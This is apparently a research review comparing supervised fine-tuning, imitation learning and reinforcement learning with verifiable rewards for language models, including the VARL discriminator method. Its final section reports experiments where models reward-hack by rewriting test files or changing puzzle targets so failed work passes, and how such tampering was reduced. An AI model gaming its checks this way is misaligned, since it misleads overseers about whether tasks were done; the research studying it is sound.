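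Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this worry on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never produced it in 170 attempts. The model learned unknown facts slowly, and brief training on them did little harm. But when it trained long enough to memorize a set that was half unknown facts, its accuracy on other questions dropped from 43.0 to 38.8 percent. When the set contained only unknown facts, continued training lowered accuracy from 95.6 to 55.8 percent on questions the model had originally answered reliably.

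The researchers then replaced the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". The model now answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. Right answers fell from 43 to 36 percent of the whole test, but wrong answers fell from 57 to 22 percent. The "I don't know" labels came from the model's own failures, not from watching people.

Later work challenges part of the explanation. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented facts about places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. After 10,000 facts, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 percentage points with the realistic names and only 2.1 with the codes. Both kinds of training reward the model for asserting something it didn't know, so if a learned habit of assertion were the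 main cause, both should do equal harm. The main cause seems to be that new facts interfere with similar ones already stored.

This is good evidence about facts the model used to know, but the test included only questions about such facts, so it doesn't show how the model handles questions it never could answer. Gekhman and colleagues cite work by Kang and colleagues, who found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions much as their training examples responded to unfamiliar ones. If so, models would learn from those examples whether to assert an answer or abstain.

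Learners also copy their teacher's confidence. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied training in which the same model is both teacher and learner, but the teacher also sees extra information, such as a worked solution. After one form of this training, an 8-billion-parameter model was right on 49 percent of science questions and stated an average confidence of 97 percent. It was already overconfident before training, with 31 percent accuracy and 90 percent confidence. The researchers then replaced the teacher's confidence with a target based on the learner's own success rate over several attempts, such as 0.375 for three right answers in eight. Average confidence dropped to 38 percent, which was somewhat too low, while accuracy stayed at about 50 percent.

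Someone who already knows the answer also has less reason to express doubt along the way. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a model solved math problems with and without a correct solution in view. It used words such as "wait" and "maybe" 182.5 times per response without the solution and 8.8 times with it. Training the model on 800 correct responses written with the solution in view cut its score on a competition from 54.8 to 20.2 percent, while training it on 800 correct responses written without the solution cut the score only to 51.0 percent. The responses written with the solution were also much shorter, so the missing doubt may not fully explain the drop. The teachers in both studies were models, but a person who writes out a textbook solution usually knows the answer too.

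### What the learner has to find out for itself

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) describes a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher can see the goal and walks straight to it, going left half the time and right half the time. A learner that sees only one step ahead and copies the teacher learns to step left or right with equal probability. When each end is ten steps from the start, it takes an average of 91 steps to reach the goal. Walking to one end and turning back if necessary would take an average of 19, but the teacher never demonstrates this because it never needs to search. Experts' answers likewise contain few examples of looking something up or asking for a missing detail.

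The gap can close if the learner can discover what the demonstrator knew. A coding agent can run the program and see whether the bug is still there, and a careful reader can find the flaw in a math problem. A person's refusal is then a good example to copy, because the same facts justify the same response from the model.

Human demonstrations might also show how sure someone should be before answering in a given situation. If a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses $k$ and abstaining scores 0, answering is worthwhile when the probability of being right, $p$, is above $k/(1+k)$. A wrong answer about a drug dose might do 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, which puts the threshold at 95 percent. In a pub quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is zero. People know a lot about the harm mistakes can do that a pass/fail check leaves out. But their answers are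 weak evidence of the threshold unless they also record how sure they were. If an expert is nearly certain of everything they say, their answers reveal little about whether 60 percent certainty would have been enough.

The probability $p$ is the learner's own chance of being right. A pharmacist with a 99 percent chance of being right and a model with a 30 percent chance should respond differently to the same question, so the pharmacist's answer can't show the model what to do. The model's chance also changes as it trains, so even "I don't know" labels made for that model go out of date. Estimating $p$ requires the model's own attempts and some way to check them. A verifier can check them, but using its verdict as the whole reward encourages the model to guess.

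## What plain imitation recovers and where it fails

A model can learn how a pharmacist writes from the pharmacist's answers, but not how sure it should be. SFT on these answers is the simplest way to teach the style, and it needs surprisingly few examples. There is an older dispute about whether it also teaches the pharmacist's competence.

### Manner from a thousand examples

Two papers from May 2023 set out the positions on plain imitation. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Meta model on just 1,000 examples, without any reinforcement learning. People had written nearly all of the examples, which comprised 400 answers from the question site Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit, 200 answers by the researchers, and 50 examples from an existing dataset. The topics varied widely, but the researchers kept the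 style uniform. For instance, they dropped Stack Exchange answers written in the first person and often opened their own answers by acknowledging the question.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts, and judged LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 percent of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same Meta model trained on 52,000 model-written examples. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model gains almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use when responding to users. They called this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis.

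Crowd workers' ratings can overstate how much imitation recovers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT's outputs rather than people's. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The imitators did pick up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, an imitator did so 81 percent of the time, up from 13 percent before training and close to the 83 percent for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. One imitator's explanation of a machine learning algorithm had the same layout and confident tone as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong.

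Imitation could raise competence on tasks the examples covered. The same 13-billion-parameter model scored 27 after training on about 6,000 factual questions with ChatGPT's answers. Broad imitation, however, reproduced ChatGPT's style without its general ability.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both hold that pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge and that fine-tuning changes how the model presents it. This is fairly good news for teaching qualities that a verifier doesn't check, since many of them concern presentation. However, both papers studied the general format of a helpful assistant, and neither tested a norm such as leaving working code alone.

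*LIMA* reports one small result on something closer to judgment, which is how a model handles harmful requests. Thirteen of its training examples showed a person partly or fully refusing such a request and explaining why. The trained model responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit. The model seems to have learned more from these examples about what a refusal looks like than about when to refuse.

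### Errors off the demonstrated path

A demonstration shows what an expert does in the situations experts get into, but a policy trained on demonstrations has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. Suppose that while fixing a function, it leaves out a necessary line. If no demonstrator made that mistake, the examples don't show how to continue from there, and the policy's next choice is more likely to be wrong too.

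Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on how bad this can get. A task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost. If the policy $\pi$ departs from the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert encounters, then

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

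The square appears because the policy has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and every step after the first mistake is also wrong. A 100-step task then has about 4.9 wrong steps on average, and a 200-step task has about 18.8, nearly four times as many. If the policy could return to the expert's path immediately after each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

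Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), is to collect the expert's advice where the learner actually goes:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstrations.
2. The learner attempts the task itself.
3. The expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The learner trains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

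With enough rounds, the bound improves to

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate any single policy could achieve across the situations in all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the cost grows in proportion to $T$. When one mistake ruins the whole task, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the improvement disappears.

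Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game, with a person supplying the steering, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. It beat earlier methods on both. The procedure resembles a senior programmer reviewing an apprentice's own repairs, and both are laborious because the expert has to respond to every situation the learner gets into. RLVR also trains on the learner's own attempts and takes much less expert labor, but a "fail" verdict doesn't show what an expert would have done.

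*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows why the squared bound is too pessimistic for language models, which may write thousands of tokens per answer. It analyzes imitation with the logarithmic objective that SFT uses, and bounds the error over a whole sequence instead of multiplying up the errors of single steps. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner uses one set of parameters at every step, the number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to the task's length. If the total reward also has a fixed range, as with a single pass or fail at the end, the number needn't grow with length at all.

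In that setting, asking the expert for corrections can't improve the guarantee without further assumptions. But the main results assume that the learner can represent the expert exactly. They are also weaker for experts whose behavior varies, where the squared growth can return, and a dataset written by thousands of programmers varies a great deal. Foster and colleagues expect corrections to help in practice, for reasons that existing theory is too coarse to capture.

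### Copying what accompanies the reason

A learner can also predict the expert's actions very well but learn the wrong reason for them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on video of the windshield and dashboard can predict braking from the light, but on the road it brakes only when the light is already on. A network trained on the windshield view alone has to predict braking from the pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

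De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving an imitator more information made it drive worse. Two networks learned to drive in a realistic driving game, and only one received the car's recent path as input. That network predicted held-out demonstrations better, but it needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and had nearly twice as many collisions. A developer who looked only at how well each network predicted the demonstrations would have chosen the worse driver.

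Past actions are a common source of this confusion, because people often continue what they were just doing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls it the copycat problem when the learner repeats the expert's previous action. A language model's input always includes its own earlier output, so it is at least exposed to the same risk.

To find the real causes, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs hidden. They then narrowed down the subsets either by asking the expert what to do in the situations where versions of the network with different inputs hidden disagreed most, or by letting those versions act and favoring the ones that earned the most reward. The second method needs no further help from the expert, so a reward can correct a mistake in imitation.

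A verifiable reward can reveal a mistake in an imitation policy only if the mistake affects the reward. Suppose programmers make small edits to old code because many other programs depend on it, and old code in the dataset also happens to lack type annotations. A policy could learn to make small edits wherever annotations are missing and to rewrite everything else. If both kinds of repair pass the tests, the tests won't reveal the confusion. Asking a programmer to repair the same old function with annotations added would reveal it, because the programmer would still make a small edit where the policy would rewrite the function.

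Recording more about the demonstrator may also help. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of a person's gaze to steer an imitator toward the features that mattered. A comparable record for a programmer might be which files they opened before deciding how much to change.

### When the rules change

The most quoted comparison of the two kinds of training is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), whose title states its conclusion. Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model combines four cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In the navigation task, the model learned to turn by compass directions, such as "north", but the test required "left" and "right".

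All runs started from the same model, which had already had some SFT. The researchers then gave it either more SFT or reinforcement learning, with the same amount of compute. The table shows results under the changed rules, measured by games solved in the card task and correct steps in the navigation task.

| Task | Start (%) | After more SFT (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
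| Cards, shown as an image | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with street images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Text navigation had the most striking result, falling from 80.8 to 1.3 percent. This looks like causal confusion again. Every demonstration followed the same rule, so the model could fit them all without using the sentence in the prompt that stated the rule. The failure also resembles that of the repair model, which learned to undo planted bugs but then couldn't fix unfamiliar ones.

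"RL generalizes" is a generous description of the reinforcement learning results. On the card game, reinforcement learning gained only 3 or 4 points under the new rule, and the gain depended on letting the model try again after feedback from the verifier. It was about half a point with one attempt per problem and about 6 points with ten. The SFT examples, by contrast, were single perfect answers. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on transcripts that contained errors and the verifier's messages, but performance under the new rule still fell. They concluded that memorization comes from SFT itself and not from the choice of data.

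*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) disputes that conclusion. It attributes the gap to the data and proposes closing it by filtering the SFT examples. It also points out that SFT on a stronger model's outputs has matched or beaten reinforcement learning in some settings. The experiments of Chu and colleagues also don't establish how SFT on human examples would perform. Their demonstrations were optimal answers to synthetic or simulated problems, apparently produced without human writers, and they followed a single rule, whereas demonstrations from a thousand programmers would have followed more than one.

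### Forgetting, and the nearest solution

SFT can also damage abilities that have nothing to do with the new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Scores on those benchmarks fell as the model learned the new task with SFT, but barely moved with GRPO. Larger models of 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same tradeoff on the chemistry questions.

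The best predictor of forgetting was how far the policy had moved from the starting model on the new task, measured by KL divergence. A toy task from the same paper helps show why the methods differ. A network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, every even answer is correct. Suppose it starts with probabilities of 0.4 for "4", 0.3 for "6", 0.1 for "0" and 0.2 for odd answers. The nearest perfect policy drops the odd answers and keeps the rest in proportion, at 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. Its divergence from the start is $\log(1/0.8)$, or about 0.22. If the demonstrated answer for even digits is always "0", SFT leads to an equally accurate policy with a divergence of $\log(1/0.1)$, or about 2.3.

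Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, training on a pass/fail reward ends at the nearest perfect policy even without a KL penalty, because the policy learns from its own samples. A simpler method that trained only on the policy's own correct answers caused roughly as little forgetting as GRPO. In the toy task, SFT on labels from the nearest perfect policy caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the forgetting comes from the policy the demonstrations teach, not from SFT itself.

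If the theorem held exactly for language models, a policy that started with human habits would keep them in their original proportions among its passing outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, and the narrowing that other researchers have measured shows that the proportions do shift. The benchmarks in *RL's Razor* test knowledge and skill, so they would not detect a change in manner.

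Staying close to the starting model protects what it can already do, but can make it harder to teach a new way of working. If the starting model usually rewrites whole functions, the nearest policy that passes every test still does so. Demonstrations of small fixes are useful because they move the policy away from whole-function rewrites, though the model may forget some of its existing skills. It remains unclear how much forgetting human examples would cause, because DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o wrote the mathematics and chemistry demonstrations in these experiments.

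### Solutions the model didn't have

Demonstrations can also extend a model's abilities. The evidence comes from *distillation*, which here means SFT on a stronger model's outputs. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares two models trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The one trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning could solve problems that the original couldn't solve even in many attempts, while the one trained with RLVR stayed within the range of problems the original could solve.

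Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, gave each model thousands of attempts per problem to count the correct solutions it gained and lost through RLVR. One 1.5-billion-parameter model could find 2,388 correct solutions both before and after RLVR, 175 only before, and 48 only after. Two 14-billion-parameter models lost far fewer, at 23 solutions each. These results come from small models under particular training recipes and don't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

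Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, qualify both halves of this picture. They distinguish accuracy, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, from capability, the chance of solving it given many attempts. RLVR raised accuracy on easier problems but lowered it on the hardest ones, so capability didn't improve. Yet in their small models it also produced good responses that had been absent before training. Distillation always raised accuracy, but it raised capability only when the teacher's outputs contained knowledge the student lacked. When the outputs contained only patterns of reasoning, accuracy on the hardest problems fell, as it did under RLVR. The conference version, *RLVR vs. Distillation*, presents the point about new knowledge as a conjecture.

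An example is most valuable when it fills a gap in what the model can do. Demonstrations have to teach a technique that is new to the model, but if it can already make a one-line fix and tends not to, they only need to make it do so more often.

### When examples leave little for the check to add

The small comparison by Sagtani and Garg is the clearest case against the view that the real gains come from reinforcement learning. Each problem describes a failing AI training run, with its settings and logs. The model must name the fault, calculate certain quantities and correct the settings, and a program gives partial credit for each part. The table shows the average scores in the full study, where 1 is perfect.

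| Training | Hard problems | Unfamiliar variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| GRPO only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

After SFT, GRPO added less than one point out of 100. For the hard problems that tested calculation or interacting faults, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.06 to 0.51, which includes zero. For the unfamiliar variants, the interval ran from 0.02 to 0.68. Someone who compared only the final model with the untrained one would have seen a gain of about 52 points and might have credited it to reinforcement learning.

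SFT did well even on the unfamiliar variants. This seems to contradict Chu and colleagues, but the variants changed the wording and details of the problems and left the correct way to solve them the same, while in the card game the rule itself changed. Imitation apparently works much better when the wording and details are new than when the rule is.

The conditions also favored SFT. The program that generated the problems also supplied the demonstrations, so every one was perfect, unlike human examples. Reinforcement learning ran for only 60 steps on a 3-billion-parameter model, and the whole study cost less than nine dollars in computing. Sagtani and Garg limit their conclusion to that scale. They also suggest that GRPO should add more when the errors left after SFT vary from one attempt to the next, so that some attempts in a group score better than others.

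### Examples as preparation for reinforcement learning

Examples can matter even when they don't solve the task, because they determine what the policy tries. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, on the game Countdown, where a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out poor at the game, but after the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent.

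The researchers traced the gap to four habits: checking a result, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals, and working backward from the target. Qwen already showed these habits before reinforcement learning, especially the first two, while Llama rarely did. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a habit that appears in successful attempts, so it had little to strengthen in Llama.

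Gandhi and colleagues then had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write examples of these habits, and fine-tuned Llama on them before reinforcement learning. Llama matched or overtook Qwen. The improvement came from the habits rather than from correct answers or extra length. Llama did just as well when the researchers used only examples with wrong solutions, but it stayed at 30 to 35 percent when they replaced the reasoning with placeholder text of the same length.

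This agrees with Li and colleagues, who found that in longer reasoning, shuffling the steps did much more harm than wrong answers did. Removing typical reasoning keywords from the examples also did little harm. A learner seems to need the sequence of trying, noticing a problem and changing course, but not the phrases that usually signal it.

People sometimes write such sequences down, though finished work usually omits them. In a further experiment, Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on material from mathematical web pages, selected to contain more of the four habits. Llama's improvement under reinforcement learning then matched Qwen's. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing human examples as preparation for reinforcement learning, because the material at least began as human writing.

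Reinforcement learning didn't preserve everything Llama learned from the examples. When Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened setting intermediate goals and working backward. Yet each of those two lasted when the examples paired it only with backtracking. Whether a habit lasts may therefore depend on which other habits compete with it, as well as on its usefulness. A manner that never helps the policy pass should be even less likely to last, and Damani and colleagues found that SFT followed by RLVR didn't keep the human manner of the examples.

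## Learning a reward from demonstrations and combining it with a check

When a developer runs SFT and then RLVR, the second stage does not use the demonstrations directly. Another approach turns the demonstrations into a reward and uses them throughout reinforcement learning. The policy still learns from its own attempts, but two repairs that both pass can receive different rewards.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations. The older algorithms are slow because many of them rerun reinforcement learning each time they update their estimate of the reward.

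### Imitation with a discriminator

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, avoid this by training two networks side by side. One is the policy. The other is a *discriminator*, which receives a situation $s$ and an action $a$ and estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that the pair came from the expert and not from the policy. The discriminator's training objective is

$$\max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\log D(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log(1-D(s,a))\right]$$

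(Ho and Ermon label the two sources the other way round, which changes nothing of substance.) Training repeats three steps:

1. The policy attempts the task.
2. The discriminator trains to tell these attempts from the expert's.
3. The policy trains by reinforcement learning to take actions that the discriminator attributes to the expert.

With an ideal discriminator, this process minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy's situations and actions and the expert's. A policy that only copies actions can drift off the demonstrated path, but here drifting lowers the reward because the comparison includes situations. Unlike DAgger, the method doesn't need the expert to label anything during training.

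Ho and Ermon tested the discriminator method on nine simulated control tasks, with trained policies as the experts. On the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70 percent of expert performance, even with few demonstrations. On a simulated walking humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while plain imitation never got above 60 percent of the expert's performance. Plain imitation needed fewer demonstrations on one task, moving a robot arm to a target. The discriminator method also needed about as much practice as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

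They also explain why earlier methods often failed. Those methods assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features that researchers picked, such as a car's speed and its distance from the lane markings. If no such sum explains the expert's behavior, a policy can match the expert on every feature and still behave differently. On one task, two of these methods did worse than choosing actions at random. A discriminator can use any difference it finds, so researchers don't have to list the features in advance.

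### Adding a verifier

In July 2026, Damani and colleagues combined a discriminator with a verifier in a method they call VARL, for Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning. For each prompt $x$, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight attempts, and the verifier checks each one.
2. A *feature map* $\phi$ reduces each attempt $y$ to the part that the discriminator should compare. For program repair, it deletes the model's reasoning and keeps the code.
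3. The discriminator estimates the probability $D(\phi(y),x)$ that the result came from the demonstrations.
4. The attempt earns the product of the two signals:

$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}_{y\equiv y^*}\cdot D(\phi(y),x)$$

5. GRPO updates the policy, and the discriminator trains on passing attempts and human demonstrations.

The discriminator starts as a copy of the same language model with a classifier on top. Such pairs of networks are hard to train, so Damani and colleagues added several safeguards. The discriminator trains alone for the first 20 steps. Half of the model outputs it trains on are recent, and half are sampled at random from all earlier passing attempts, so that it can still detect old faults. It also stops updating whenever it classifies at least 80 percent of the latest batch correctly, because the policy learns little from a discriminator that rejects everything.

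### The mathematics of matching

Let $\rho(z)$ be the share of human demonstrations with feature $z$, and $\pi(z)$ the share of the policy's outputs with that feature. Given equal numbers of both, an ideal discriminator outputs

$$D^*(z) = \frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)}$$

Suppose 90 percent of human repairs are small fixes, but only 10 percent of the policy's are. A small fix then gets a reward of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, and a rewrite gets 0.1. In a group of eight passing repairs, with one small fix and seven rewrites, the average reward is 0.2. Damani and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so the small fix has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.2 = +0.7 and each rewrite has 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. Ordinary GRPO would have learned nothing from this group, because all eight repairs pass and would get the same reward.

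Damani and colleagues show that the policy's expected reward is its pass rate $\alpha$ times a matching term $A$:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \alpha A, \qquad A = \sum_z \pi(z)D^*(z) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_z \frac{(\rho(z)-\pi(z))^2}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)}$$

In the example, $A$ is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the policy makes small fixes 90 percent of the time, as people do, the discriminator can't distinguish the policy's fixes from people's, so it outputs 0.5 for everything and $A$ reaches its maximum of 0.5.

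The scores change as the policy changes. If the policy overshoots and makes small fixes 95 percent of the time, a small fix scores about 0.49 and a rewrite about 0.67, so rewriting gets the higher reward until the policy returns to the demonstrated proportions. Fixed scores for individual stories can't keep ominous stories at one in ten, but a continually retrained discriminator can push the policy toward that proportion.

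The reward is the probability $D$ itself because a common alternative, $\log(D/(1-D))$, can be negative for a rewrite that passes. If $D = 0.1$, a passing rewrite would receive $\log(0.1/0.9)$, or about −2.2. A failed attempt would receive zero, so the policy would get a higher reward by failing.

### Does correctness come first?

Damani and colleagues write that multiplying the two signals makes matching people secondary to correctness and removes the need for a weight to balance them. This is true of single attempts, because a passing attempt always gets some reward and a failed one gets none, however human it looks.

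This isn't true of whole policies. A policy that passes 40 percent of the time and matches people perfectly has an expected reward of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. One that passes every time but makes small fixes only 10 percent of the time gets 0.18. The first policy scores higher under this objective even though it fails most of its attempts.

Training could go this way. Suppose small fixes pass 40 percent of the time, rewrites always pass, and training can change only how often the policy makes each. A policy that starts with 10 percent small fixes passes 94 percent of the time. But small fixes get a higher average reward, even counting their failures, so the policy shifts toward them until they make up about 83 percent of attempts. At that point the two get the same average reward, and the policy passes about half the time. A real policy can also learn to make small fixes that work, which would reduce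 or remove this drop in the pass rate. Still, multiplication lets a gain on one goal offset a loss on the other, so it doesn't put correctness first.

The factorization also needs a correction. In Damani and colleagues' formula, $\pi(z)$ is the share of feature $z$ among all of the policy's outputs. But only passing outputs earn a reward, so the product is exact in general only if $\pi(z)$ is the share among passing outputs. Suppose half of a policy's repairs are small fixes that all fail, and half are rewrites that all pass. With shares taken over all outputs, the formula gives an expected reward of about 0.20. All passing outputs are rewrites, which earn 0.1/1.1 each, so the correct figure is about 0.045.

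The mistake does no harm in practice, because the algorithm trains the discriminator only on passing attempts. But the corrected version shows that the reward ignores what failed attempts look like. An honest "I don't know" still earns nothing, even if every expert would have said it. VARL can teach a policy how people give right answers, but not when they decline to answer, unless the verifier accepts declining.

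### Repairing contest programs

For the bug-fixing experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on their 22,000 contest repairs and tested on 500 others. They compared VARL with SFT, RLVR and a version that used only the discriminator's reward. They prompted every model to correct the code and not rewrite it from scratch.

VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent, about as much as RLVR did, but its edits were close in size to the human ones. RLVR's edits were far larger, despite the prompt. SFT and the discriminator-only version also made small edits but did little to raise accuracy.

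One program in the paper shows the difference. It uses Python's `^` operator as if it meant "to the power of", and it stores the result of `.sort()`, which returns nothing. The SFT model fixed the operator but left the sorting mistake, so the program still crashed. The RLVR model replaced the whole program with a different method that gave wrong answers. VARL's model fixed both mistakes and left the rest of the program unchanged.

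The main attraction of the approach is that the discriminator learned to prefer small edits from the human examples, without anyone programming it to measure edit size. Its inputs were the problem, the faulty program and the proposed repair.

The experiment doesn't show that a discriminator is the best way to teach this habit. The baselines didn't include an explicit penalty on edit size, which worked well in other repair experiments. They also left out SFT followed by RLVR. Because the human examples contain no reasoning, the researchers started all the reinforcement learning runs from the original model rather than the SFT model.

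### Stories, with a model as the verifier

No program can check whether a story is good, so the second experiment used another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, as the "verifier." It compared each story with a human story written for the same prompt, and a story counted as "correct" if Gemini picked it over the human one. The experiment therefore combines a discriminator with the fixed preferences of one model rather than an objective check.

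Damani and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,000 popular stories from a Reddit writing forum and started every other method from that model. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, judged stories for 200 new prompts. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 percent, where 50 percent would mean equal quality.

RLVR won slightly more often, but its stories were much more alike. GPT-5.5 labeled 15 features of each story, such as genre, tone and pacing. More than half of the RLVR stories were ominous, compared with about a tenth of the human ones. Thirty percent of the RLVR stories were overwritten, while almost none from the other methods were. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human proportions. SFT alone made the stories less human by the same measures, because they lost coherence and got stuck in loops.

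The feature map made a large difference here. In the main experiment, Gemini summarized each story under five headings: plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. The discriminator compared these summaries, not the stories. Given the full text instead, it relied heavily on length. The policy's stories swung between longer and shorter as it adapted to the changing reward, and the judge gave them lower scores.

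Summaries prevent that, but they give Gemini a lot of influence. Gemini judged the stories during training and also wrote the descriptions that the discriminator compared, which included assessments of quality. If its summaries of human stories often mentioned loose ends, the discriminator would reward loose ends. Using GPT-5.5 for the final evaluation guards against a policy that merely learned Gemini's preferences, though the two models may share some of them.

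### A test file that the model can rewrite

The third experiment concerns reward hacking. It uses an environment from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), based on the number puzzle Countdown. The model receives one file with the numbers and a blank for the answer, and another with the test. It returns both files, so it can either solve the puzzle or change the test so that any answer passes.

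Khalifa and colleagues found that demonstrations can teach a model to cheat. They collected about 15,600 passing puzzle solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. In 1.2 percent of them, o4-mini had tampered with the files when it couldn't find an answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct didn't learn to tamper from RLVR alone, but it tampered in 96 percent of its outputs after SFT on these examples followed by RLVR. It nearly always rewrote the test, so the examples seem to have taught it that particular trick. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, learned to tamper without any examples, but it did so by changing the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

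Damani and colleagues used the smaller model, 15,000 training examples and 800 test puzzles. Their demonstrations also came from o4-mini, not people, and a tenth of them contained tampering. VARL raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 percent, nearly matching a model trained with a test it couldn't change. The VARL model tampered in about 1 percent of outputs, compared with more than 96 percent for SFT followed by RLVR. They measured tampering by running each solution against the original test. As described, this method might miss a model that changed the target in its own answer file.

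VARL's policy began to tamper around step 30 of training but soon stopped. Damani and colleagues suggest that once tampering became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that an output came from the policy, which reduced the reward for tampering.

That explains why tampering fell, but not why it fell so far. An ideal discriminator would not penalize tampering that was only as frequent as in the demonstrations, so a policy that matched them perfectly would still have tampering in a tenth of its passing outputs. The stored examples may explain why the rate fell below that. The discriminator kept training on outputs from when the policy tampered often, so it could keep penalizing tampering after the policy had mostly stopped.

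VARL did much worse on this task when it added the rewards instead of multiplying them. With addition, a tampered solution earns at least 1 for passing the flawed test, even if the discriminator gives it zero, while an honest attempt that fails earns less than 1. In bug fixing, adding and multiplying worked about equally well, probably because the goals of keeping an edit small and making the repair work conflict less.

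A developer who knows about the flaw has easier options, the simplest of which is to stop the model from submitting its own test. Khalifa and colleagues also removed every tampered example before SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model. Tampering then stayed near zero during RLVR, and true accuracy reached about 78 percent, higher than with any other remedy they tried. Comparing the returned files with the originals and penalizing changes also worked. Removing the tampered examples might not have been enough for the smaller model, which learned to tamper without them. VARL is more interesting for flaws that nobody has noticed, but it needs demonstrations that mostly avoid those flaws. Damani and colleagues don't claim it will always prevent reward hacking.

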